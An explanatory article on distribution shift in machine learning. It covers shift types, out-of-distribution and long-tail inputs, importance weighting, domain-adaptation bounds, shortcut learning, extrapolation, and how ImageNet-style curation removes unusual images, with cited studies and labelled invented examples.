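# Distribution shift between curated training data and the real world, and how models handle rare inputs

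## What distribution shift is and which inputs count as rare

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. "Distribution" here means how often each kind of input, with its correct answer, appears in a given source. A shop's product photographs and the snapshots on a customer's phone have different distributions, even if both show the same kettles. A model trained on the product photographs may do badly on the snapshots, and it is most likely to make mistakes on inputs that were scarce or absent in its training data.

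Most of the models discussed here learn from examples paired with the right answer, or label, such as photographs marked "dog" or "cat". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers on those examples are mostly right. A model could get them right by memorising them, so developers hold back some examples as a test set and measure accuracy there. A test set becomes a benchmark when many groups use it to compare their models. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split between training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. For some years, researchers tried out new methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy on it has reached about 99.87%, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes it as essentially solved.

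A test score is a fair estimate of a model's accuracy in use if the training examples, test examples and later inputs all come from the same distribution. Whether 99.87% on MNIST carries over to digits scrawled on a wet parcel depends on this assumption. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) observed in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* that real applications often break it.

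A held-out test set cannot reveal a skew that it shares with the training data. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students instead. It consulted several of the textbook's writers, who replied that a classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly but for the wrong reasons, since students differ from elderly patients in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking. A test set held back from the same samples would have shown the same near-perfect score, but that score would not have carried over to healthy older men.

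### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint probability P(x, y) of an input x and its label y can be factored as P(x) × P(y | x), the probability of the input times the probability of the label given that input, or as P(y) × P(x | y). The standard types of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same, so the inputs look different but the correct answer for any given input does not change. The textbook's example is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons, where the correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat".

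In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. Raschka's *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter trained on mail that is half spam and then used where only 10% of messages are spam. To take invented error rates, suppose the filter catches 90% of spam and wrongly flags 10% of legitimate mail. In the half-spam mailbox, 90% of flagged messages are spam. In the real one, 1,000 messages include 100 spam messages, of which the filter flags 90, and 900 legitimate ones, of which it also flags 90. Half of the flagged messages are now legitimate, even though neither the filter nor what spam looks like has changed.

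Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the same input calls for a different answer. For example, a can of fizzy drink is "soda" in one part of the United States and "pop" in another. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider this the hardest of the three types to handle. Even a large number of new, unlabelled pictures of the can would not show that the word for it had changed.

Researchers do not all define these terms the same way. When Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift, they found several that require P(y | x) to stay fixed, one that requires it to change, and a paper that gives two conflicting definitions. They chose the fixed version because it was closest to common use. In their account, covariate shift suits problems where the input determines the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift suits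 problems where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms.

### Out-of-distribution relative to what

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Whether an input is OOD therefore depends on the training set. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats OOD as a mismatch between the conditions of training and those of later use. A picture of an aeroplane is OOD for a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs, but ordinary for a model trained on airport photographs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that the cat-and-dog classifier may still confidently put the aeroplane in one of its two classes. When developers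 keep a model's training data private, outsiders often cannot tell whether an input is OOD.

A dog can also be OOD for a dog classifier, because being in-distribution depends on more than an input's category. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, defines in-distribution data by the particular breeds, backgrounds, poses and lighting in the training images, and notes that missing breeds leave "holes".

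*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image models on subtypes that were absent from training but belonged to categories the models had learned, as an unfamiliar breed still belongs to "dog". Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points on three of the four datasets and by 7 to 13 on the fourth. The models' confidence, meaning the probability they assigned to their own answers, fell by only 2 to 16 points, to 64–90%, while accuracy fell to 30–70%. A user who relied on the confidence figure would have had little warning that accuracy had dropped so far.

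The term is also broad, because any difference between two distributions satisfies the plain definition, whether the test images are slightly dimmer than the training images or consist of random static. For this reason, Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, separate four types of OOD data. They worry that people will mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general.

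### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

Inputs can be unfamiliar to a model for quite different reasons, and discussions of robustness often run them together.

Some rare inputs are common in the world but missing from the dataset. Chairs often lie on their sides when people move house, for example, but people who photograph chairs mostly stand them up first. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, complained that the sources of image datasets show objects in "stereotypical rotations with little occlusion", and had workers pose chairs, teapots and other objects at random angles in their own homes. *Objaverse* (2022), which presents a large collection of 3D models, makes the same point with a television, which few people would photograph while crouching on the floor behind it. The textbook describes a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the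 face filled the frame, because the training set had none. Gaps like these are the easiest to close, because the missing scenes are easy to find and only need to be photographed.

An overturned lorry is rare in the world itself. Early on 1 June 2020, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a white lorry lying across a highway in Taiwan, while another vehicle slowed and went round it, according to Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020). The driver, who was unhurt, told emergency responders that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. That is only the driver's account, and it doesn't explain why the car did not stop. The scene is still a good example of a rare input, because developers could film ordinary roads for a long time without recording an overturned lorry.

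Any single scene of that sort barely affects an accuracy figure, but together such scenes affect it a great deal. They form the long tail, the many kinds of input that are each rare but together common. As an invented example, suppose there are 2,000 kinds of unusual scene and each makes up one input in 10,000. Together they are 20% of the inputs the model will receive. If a dataset consists of 10,000 inputs drawn at random, each unusual kind has about a 37% chance of not appearing at all. About 735 of the 2,000 will be missing, and most of the others will appear only once or twice. These gaps come from random sampling alone, before any annotator has thrown out a confusing picture.

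Another kind of rare input almost never occurs in nature but is easy for a person to judge. A five-legged dog is an example, since a person can count the legs at a glance. A picture like this, which shows a familiar thing with one fact changed, is called a counterfactual image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used such images to test vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. The experimenters generated pictures of 91 well-known animals (23 birds and 68 mammals), each with one extra leg, and rendered every picture at three sizes, for 273 images in all. Such inputs rarely occur in use, so errors on them barely reduce everyday accuracy, but they are useful for checking whether a model's answer is based on the picture or on what is usually true of dogs.

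Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, often through changes too small for a person to notice. They are a security problem, and a model's performance on them poorly predicts how it will handle rare inputs that nobody has altered, such as a picture of a toppled chair.

### How an average conceals the long tail

A benchmark score is normally a single average. If the inputs fall into k groups, and w is a group's share of the total and a is the model's accuracy on that group, then

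overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

A larger share of unusual inputs can lower a model's accuracy even when the model doesn't change. Suppose a model is right on 95% of ordinary images and 40% of unusual ones. If 1% of the benchmark is unusual, the model scores 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 40% = 94.45%. If 20% of real inputs are unusual, its accuracy in use is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 40% = 84%.

The same arithmetic can put two models in the wrong order. Let an equally invented Model B be slightly worse than the first model, A, on ordinary images and far better on unusual ones:

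| | Benchmark (1% unusual) | Real use (20% unusual) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: 95% on ordinary images, 40% on unusual | 94.45% | 84.0% |
| Model B: 94% on ordinary images, 80% on unusual | 93.86% | 91.2% |

Anyone who chose by benchmark score would pick A, which would make about 16 errors per 100 real inputs, compared with about 9 for B. Developers who compete on the benchmark also have little reason to work on unusual images, because raising A's accuracy on them from 40% to 80% would add only 0.4 points to its score.

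These sums assume that accuracy within each group stays the same while the groups' shares change. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call this subpopulation shift in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts. They describe a distribution as a mixture of groups whose weights differ between training and test. In one of their datasets, where the task is to identify land use from satellite images, a model was 55.3% accurate on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa. Its overall accuracy would depend mostly on how many images of each region the test included, so Koh and colleagues typically judge models in this setting by their accuracy on the worst group. They treat separately the case where a group is absent from training, such as a hospital that contributed no slides. The formula still holds in that case, but the accuracy for the new group is unknown.

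A good average can also hide gaps of this size. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reports results by subject for programs that detect fake news on Chinese social media. One program averages 88.65% but scores 97.37% on military stories and 75.00% on science. Two others have nearly equal averages, 91.58% and 91.63%, but score 86.96% and 89.66% on their weakest subjects.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, tested 36 language models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They sorted each benchmark's questions into groups, scored how evenly a model's performance was spread across them, and then checked whether the overall score changed when they removed questions from over-represented groups. The score stayed fairly steady on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often shifted by a statistically significant amount on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. The groups were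 based on similarities in each model's own predictions. Fixed groups that did not depend on the model gave similar results, which suggests that the grouping method did not create the unevenness.

Reporting a separate average for OOD data does not remove the problem, because OOD data has a tail too. Models that do better in-distribution usually do better on OOD test sets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched such test sets for images where this relation reverses. They trained up to 1,800 models to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones and tested them on X-rays from a source outside the training data. Over the whole test set, the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal. Within a subset of 55,000 images, about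 three quarters of the total, it was −0.60. The overall correlation was still positive because accuracy on the remaining quarter rose steeply enough with in-distribution accuracy to outweigh the fall on the subset.

An algorithm picked those images because they produce a reversal, so three quarters is the most the search could find, not an estimate of what a typical hospital would see. On a set of sketches, the reversal covered only about 6% of the images. Salaudeen and colleagues confirmed the result on models that were not used to select the images, so it is not just an artefact of the search. Subsets chosen at random kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images showed hardly any correlation, so general difficulty does not explain the reversal. Some of the affected patients also had medical conditions in common. Models with better overall performance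 did worse on people with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, or with an enlarged central chest cavity.

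## What theory can and cannot promise about unfamiliar inputs

Theoretical guarantees about covariate shift are strongest when every kind of input the model meets in use also appeared in training, however rarely. Formally, this means that the training distribution's support, the set of inputs to which it gives a probability above zero, covers everything the model will meet. A developer who knows how common each kind of input is in both settings can then estimate the model's error in use without collecting new labels, by giving more weight to existing examples of inputs that are more common in use than in training.

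### Reweighting the examples

Let p(x) be the probability of an input x in training, q(x) its probability in use, and L(x) the model's average error on it. Adding up over all inputs, and then multiplying and dividing by p(x), gives

error in use = Σ q(x) L(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × L(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution with each example weighted by q(x)/p(x), a method called importance weighting. The same L(x) can appear on both sides only because covariate shift does not change the correct answers, and the division works only if p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is.

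The same weights can be used in training, so that the model minimises its weighted error. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that, with enough data, the ratio q(x)/p(x) is the best weight for a model too simple to express the true relation between inputs and answers, while equal weights are best for a model that can express it. A straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where, but a model that can follow the curve doesn't have to make this compromise.

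*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) notes that the weighted error is an unbiased estimate of the error in use. This means it is right on average over many possible datasets, but it can be far off on any single one. Suppose pictures of overturned furniture make up 0.1% of the training data and 5% of the pictures in use. Each gets a weight of 50, while every other picture gets a weight of about 0.95. In 10,000 training examples, about 10 pictures then account for 5% of the total weight, so one wrong label can change the estimate by half a percentage point. If all ten happen to show dining chairs, weighting them by 50 gives the developer no information about sofas. If the training share were 0.01%, the weight would be 500, and the dataset would contain one such picture on average and quite possibly none.

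One remedy for large weights is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, as *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes. A power of one half turns 50 into about 7. The estimate becomes steadier, but it no longer matches the mix of inputs in use. *Stratified Learning* (2021) cites a proof that large weights also raise the upper limit theory can place on a model's error, weakening its guarantees. Much of the existing work therefore assumes that the weights have an upper limit or are known exactly, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026). Nobody knows the exact weights for photographs, so developers have to estimate them, for instance by training a classifier to tell training pictures from pictures in use and converting its probabilities into ratios.

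Weighting also does less for deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most image recognition. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights change a network's predictions early in training, but that the effect fades once the network can separate the classes in its training data. Weights set how much errors on rare examples count relative to errors on common ones, which matters little once the network gets every training example right. Penalizing large internal numbers restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. A small replication using tiny photographs, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same pattern. Weights remain useful for scoring a finished network on held-out examples, even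 if they barely affected its training.

If the training share is zero, the weight is 5% divided by zero, which is undefined. Two models could give identical answers on every input that might appear in training and opposite answers on overturned furniture. Both would fit any amount of training data equally well, so the data alone cannot show which is right. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, call the condition that rules this out "overlap". They describe both overlap and covariate shift as strong assumptions, and note that no statistical test can verify covariate shift when the new inputs have no labels.

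### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, did without the assumption that the correct answers stay the same. For yes-or-no classification they proved that any rule a learner might choose satisfies

error in use ≤ error on the training distribution + ½ × distance + λ

(The full version adds a term for estimating the distance from a finite sample.)

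The distance compares training inputs with inputs in use by how often the rules available to the learner disagree on them. Each pair of rules has one rate of disagreement on training inputs and another on inputs in use, and the distance is twice the largest difference between these rates for any pair. Differences between the distributions that don't affect any pair's rates add nothing. A gap in the training support is therefore not necessarily fatal. Ben-David and colleagues observe that it increases the distance only where the rules disagree about the missing inputs. If every available rule treated an overturned chair like an upright one, the lack of overturned chairs would not increase the distance.

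λ is the error of the best single rule for both settings, adding its error on the training distribution to its error in use. It covers changes in the correct answers. For the can that is "soda" in one region and "pop" in another, no rule that sees only the picture can be right in both places, and λ is large however alike the pictures are. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) accordingly warns that making two sets of inputs more similar may not be enough.

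The proof compares the chosen rule with the best joint rule. In use, the chosen rule can err only where the joint rule errs or where the two disagree. Their disagreement in use exceeds their disagreement in training by at most half the distance. Their disagreement in training is at most the sum of their training errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

If, for example, the training error is 5%, half the distance is 30 points and λ is 4 points, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 39%, though the real error could be 6%. If half the distance were 60 points, the guaranteed maximum would be 69%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from tossing a coin.

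Ben-David and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on Amazon reviews of one type of product and tested them on reviews of clothing. They estimated the distance by training another classifier to tell the two types of review apart. For both books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half. They left out λ, reasoning that a rule that counts positive and negative words should work for any product. They also noted that anyone with enough labelled data to measure λ would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. More distant products did produce higher errors, so the bound helped rank the shifts, although its values were useless as guarantees.

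Later bounds are not much better. Breitholtz and Johansson listed 25 works that propose one, none of which calculated its bound in full. Most of the bounds contain a quantity like λ that requires labels from the new setting, and many measure distance in a way that is impractical to compute for a neural network. Breitholtz and Johansson then calculated four bounds on two tasks, handwritten digits and chest X-rays, built so that covariate shift and overlap both held and no importance weight exceeded about 11. All four bounds exceeded 100% error. Some fell below 100% when the researchers used part of the data to choose a better starting point for the calculation. The tightest bound that needed no labels from the new setting was a simple one based on importance weights. Even then, the guarantee covers the average of many slightly perturbed networks rather than the single network a hospital would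 install.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, used unlabelled inputs from the new setting to seek a tighter bound. They search for a second model that agrees with the first on training data but disagrees with it as much as possible on the new data, and they treat that disagreement as a limit on how much worse the first model could be. The bound is only "almost" provable because it depends on a condition that nobody can check without labels. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that if the search misses some of the possible disagreement, the limit looks tighter but may be false. None of this work explains why, in practice, models' accuracy on shifted photographs tends to rise with their accuracy on unshifted ones.

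### Many models fit the same data

Ordinary training produces real counterparts to the two imaginary models that agree everywhere except on overturned furniture. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same accuracy on held-out data. Which model it returns depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers it starts from.

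D'Amour and colleagues' simplest case is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Case counts from those weeks reveal only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 5% at the peak of the second. Their paper includes pairs whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude. An independent measurement of how long patients stay infectious would help distinguish such pairs, but more early case counts would not.

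To see whether this happens in image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs, varying only the random starting point. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, typically deviating from that average by 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, and the typical deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on pixelated ones. The copies differed less under other shifts. On ObjectNet's photographs of household objects at odd angles, their scores were only about twice as spread out as on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

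Underspecification explains why the copies differ, but not why all 50 lost more than half their accuracy on pixelated images. A better starting point would have recovered a few points at most. D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simplified network mathematically and found that a small shift aimed at one trained copy could triple its error while hardly affecting another copy with the same error on ordinary inputs. Because they chose the shift to do damage, the result shows that such shifts exist, but not that cameras or weather produce them.

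### Shortcuts

Some models fit the training data by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer there but not in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but it did no better than guessing when stars and moons could appear in any corner, because it had learned location. Shape would have worked just as well on the training pictures, and so would counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller, so nothing in the data identified shape as the intended feature.

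In that experiment, location and shape predicted the label equally well. In real data, the shortcut can predict it better. In an invented task with two equally common classes, cows and camels, suppose the background (grass or sand) predicts the label 95% of the time in training, and the animal's shape, as far as the model can make it out, predicts it 90% of the time. On a held-out test set from the same source, the background rule will score five points higher. If the model is then used where the background carries no information about the animal, the background rule's accuracy falls to 50%, while the shape rule's stays at 90%.

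| | Training and held-out test | Background uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Background rule | 95% | 50% |
| Shape rule | 90% | 90% |

A learner that used both clues could still fail in the new setting. Suppose the two clues err independently. They then conflict in 14% of the training pictures, with background right in 9.5% of all pictures and shape right in 4.5%. The most accurate policy for the training pictures is to follow background in every conflict, which is the same as using background alone. The failure can therefore happen even with careful training, because the most accurate rule for the training pictures is the wrong one for the new setting.

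Importance weighting could expose the problem, provided that each picture contains enough for a careful viewer to name the animal. Animals on the "wrong" background make up 5% of the training pictures and 50% of the pictures in use, so each gets a weight of 10, and the background rule's weighted error comes out at the correct 50%. The method would fail if every cow in the dataset stood on grass and every camel on sand, because there would be no "wrong" background pictures to weight.

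Geirhos and colleagues argue that simply enlarging a dataset rarely removes opportunities for shortcuts, such as recognizing a cow by the grass around it, because cows spend most of their time on grass. They also describe earlier studies that traced other errors to models relying on surface texture or, in X-rays, on marks that identify the hospital.

### Extrapolating beyond the training data

Models often succeed on inputs unlike any in their training data because a learning method favours some solutions over others, a tendency called inductive bias. Geirhos and colleagues list four sources of this bias: the network's structure, its training data, the measure of error it minimises, and the procedure that adjusts it. They note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut in the star-and-moon task, because it applies the same pattern detectors at every position.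 It could therefore recognise a star in a corner where no training star had appeared. This works because position is irrelevant to whether a shape is a star. The same bias would be a handicap in reading a traffic light from a black-and-white photograph, where the position of the lit lamp indicates the signal.

In a geometric sense, models extrapolate routinely. A photograph consists of many thousands of numbers, and *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) points out that with that many dimensions, most new inputs fall outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. Falling outside the hull is therefore weak evidence that a model will fail on an input.

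How a model extrapolates beyond its training data depends on its form. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) reviews work reporting that the predictions of networks built from ReLU units, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero, follow straight lines outside the training region. Suppose such a network has fitted y = x² between −1 and 1 and continues beyond 1 at the curve's slope there. It predicts 19 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. A learner restricted to quadratic curves would get 100 from the same data. But if the true relation continued as that same straight line beyond 1, the network would be right and the quadratic learner wrong. In the paper's own experiments, inductive bias, meaning the kinds of function a model favors, also governed extrapolation, rather than the fit to the training data.

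Theorists can prove that extrapolation succeeds if they assume enough about the true relation. One strong assumption is that the relation is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. *ANGLE* (2026) uses a classical theorem that two analytic functions on a connected domain must agree everywhere if they agree exactly throughout a training region. With real data, agreement is never exact. The functions x and x + 0.001x²⁰ are both analytic and differ by at most 0.001 between −1 and 1, too little to notice in noisy measurements, but they differ by more than 1,000 at x = 2.

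A usable guarantee therefore has to limit how fast functions that fit the same training data can diverge outside it. *Into the danger zone* (2026) does this for a class of very smooth functions and proves how quickly error outside the training region shrinks as data accumulate. Its estimators must be given in advance a rough idea of how far outside that region new inputs will lie, and the theory does not cover inputs that can lie arbitrarily far away. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) needs only training samples, but assumes that the far ends of distributions follow a standard mathematical form. Such assumptions suit many physical quantities better than they suit the relation between an image's pixels and its label, and the training data cannot confirm them, because functions that violate them can fit the same data.

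*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) adapts a measure of how much the training data leaves undetermined about inputs outside its support, the region the data covers. This "extrapolation uncertainty" is the worst performance, at a given distance from the support, among all models of a given type that fit perfectly on it. It is zero on the support and grows with distance. Restricting the type of model reduces the uncertainty, but if the restriction rules out the true model, the remaining models can all give the same wrong answer.

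Some theory assumes that new cases recombine familiar parts. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) calls an unseen task reachable if it combines a known task with a change that also occurred in training. By analogy, a dataset might show chairs both upright and overturned but teapots only upright. An overturned teapot then combines a known object with a known change, and a model that had learned the change separately from the chairs could recognise it. The model would still have to handle effects specific to teapots, such as the exposure of a base that no training picture had shown.

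## How curation makes training data tidier than the world

Real homes contain overturned chairs and teapots, so if a dataset has none, some step in collecting it must have left them out. Curation means all the choices, by people or programs, about what goes into a dataset. Many of these choices happen before anyone has a dataset in mind. Others are deliberate but aren't meant to make the data tidier. For example, the team that built ImageNet wanted correct labels, but the pictures it collected resemble one another more than web pictures of the same objects do.

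### From the living room to ImageNet

Image datasets first lose variety when the photos are taken, because photographers tend to take pictures of an object in similar ways. Torralba and Efros (2011) call this capture bias in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They looked at the cars that most distinguished five datasets from one another. One dataset strongly favoured side views, ImageNet leaned towards racing cars, and a third had cars from unusual angles. A habit that all photographers share would not show up in this comparison, because every dataset would have it. Torralba and Efros note that capture bias may be similar across datasets.

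People then choose which photographs to put online. This selection is hard to measure, because nobody can sample the pictures that people deleted or left on their phones, but it is probably not random. People are presumably less likely to post a blurred or badly framed shot than a good one.

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) began building *ImageNet* with web searches. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and typed each category's synonyms into several image search engines, which *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) lists as Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query. To get more, they added related words, so that "whippet" also became "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more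 than 10,000 candidate pictures per category on average. These searches could easily miss a snapshot of a chair lying in a hallway, for instance if its owner had titled it "moving day".

Search engines may also rank images by their visual content. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes a dataset built from Flickr tags alone. The dataset excludes Google results because Google's image search relied on models trained on human-labelled examples. This was about a decade after ImageNet's images were collected, so it is only weak evidence of how the original searches worked.

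Deng and colleagues used an estimate that only about 10% of image search results were correct, so they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a set of candidate pictures with a definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia, and picked out the ones that contained the object. The researchers told workers to ignore clutter and accept partly hidden objects, so that the dataset would be diverse.

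A picture entered ImageNet only if a convincing majority of workers accepted it. The number of votes needed depended on the category. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97% confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat. With one vote against, the figures fell to 85% and 68%. Workers kept voting on a picture until its confidence score reached a set threshold, and pictures they disagreed about were less likely to reach it.

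*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version of ImageNet that became the standard benchmark, with 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training images. The labels were very accurate, with five errors among 1,500 test images checked by hand. In the average ImageNet category, the object fills 35.8% of the picture, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 categories. The difference partly reflects which objects ImageNet includes, since its 537 categories with the smallest objects also averaged 24.1%.

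ImageNet is less tidy in other ways. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, had people re-annotate 10,000 of its images and found that more than a fifth contained objects from at least two ImageNet categories. In 650 of these 2,156 images, most annotators thought the main object was something other than the labelled one. A picture labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, might show a soldier whose uniform is far more prominent than the helmet. Models still gave the ImageNet label much more often than if they had picked among the objects at random. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a shortcut from a quirk that the collection process created in the dataset: uniforms often appear in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", but pickelhaubes rarely appear in pictures labelled "military uniform".

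The original workers could not correct such labels, because they only confirmed or rejected the label the search had proposed and did not know the other categories. When Tsipras and colleagues repeated this task with several labels per image, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the ImageNet one for nearly 40% of the images. Untrained workers cannot be expected to tell apart ImageNet's 24 terrier breeds, so a picture of the wrong breed would often pass. The vote was much better at removing pictures in which people could not make out the object.

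### Selection frequency

An image's selection frequency is the share of annotators who, shown the image and a label, agree that the label fits. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, when they built new test sets by ImageNet's method. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) illustrate it in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* with pictures of thrones, which become easier to recognise as the selection frequency rises.

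A majority vote can remove many correct but unusual pictures even when most people recognise them. Suppose a search for "chair" returns 10,000 candidates: 900 upright chairs, 100 overturned chairs and 9,000 pictures of other things. Ten workers vote on each picture, independently of one another. Each has a 95% chance of accepting an upright chair, a 60% chance of accepting an overturned one and a 10% chance of accepting a wrong picture. These numbers are invented, apart from the rough size of the pool and the 10% search accuracy. The expected results are:

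| Votes needed | Upright chairs kept | Overturned chairs kept | Wrong pictures kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 900 | 100 | 9,000 |
| 5 of 10 | 900 | 83 | 15 |
| 7 of 10 | 899 | 38 | 0 |

Overturned chairs are 10% of the chairs in the pool but only 4% of those that pass the stricter vote. Every label in the resulting dataset is correct, so a check for labelling errors would not reveal the loss of overturned chairs. The looser vote keeps more than twice as many of them and lets in only 15 wrong pictures. In practice it would let in more wrong pictures, because workers would often accept a stool or an armchair, just as they accept the wrong terrier.

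Selection frequency also depends on how the experiment is run. Images from ImageNet's own test data averaged 71% when Recht and colleagues measured them with at least ten workers per task, and 85% when Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers and collected 40 votes per image. Ten votes give a noisy estimate, since an image that 70% of all workers would accept has about a 15% chance of getting five votes or fewer.

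Selection frequency does predict how well models perform, at least on average. Recht and colleagues assembled three test sets from one pool of Flickr pictures, and models' average accuracy was about 14 percentage points higher on the set with the highest selection frequency than on the set with the lowest. But Tsipras and colleagues found that models still got some images with high selection frequency wrong.

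### Rebuilding ImageNet from captions

In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2024) tested what ImageNet would have looked like if nobody had chosen its pictures by eye. They started from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million pictures with accompanying text, taken from web pages crawled between 2014 and 2021. They searched the text for ImageNet's categories and called the matching pictures LAIONet.

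A picture's text first had to contain one of the category's names, which left 21 million pictures. The text also had to be similar enough in meaning to the category's name and dictionary definition, because a word like "puma" is a name for the cougar but on the web usually refers to the brand. Shirali and Hardt measured this similarity with the text-processing part of CLIP, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2021 and trained to match images with their captions. They set the threshold as high as they could without losing many categories. They then dropped pictures that matched several categories, pictures that LAION had tagged as unsafe, and pictures that showed the category's name in writing. LAIONet contains 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

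Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet's own test images. That comparison gives every category equal weight, as ImageNet does. Some categories are far more common on the web than others. When Shirali and Hardt weighted the categories by their frequency in LAIONet, accuracy fell by another 5 to 10 points. The models tended to do worse on common objects, possibly because common objects come in more varieties. Accuracy on ImageNet's own images also fell under the new weights, so this second loss comes at least partly from giving each category about the same number of images, regardless of which images are chosen.

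The first loss could simply mean that LAIONet's pictures are harder or its labels worse. Shirali and Hardt tested this by having CLIP classify both sets by matching each picture to the category descriptions, without training on ImageNet's labels. Its accuracy differed by only 2% between them. This suggests that the two sets are similarly difficult, but it isn't conclusive. Shirali and Hardt concede that CLIP may have an advantage on LAIONet, because they used CLIP's text encoder to select the captions. LAION's makers had also used CLIP to remove pictures that did not match their text, so the pool already consisted of pictures that CLIP could connect to a caption.

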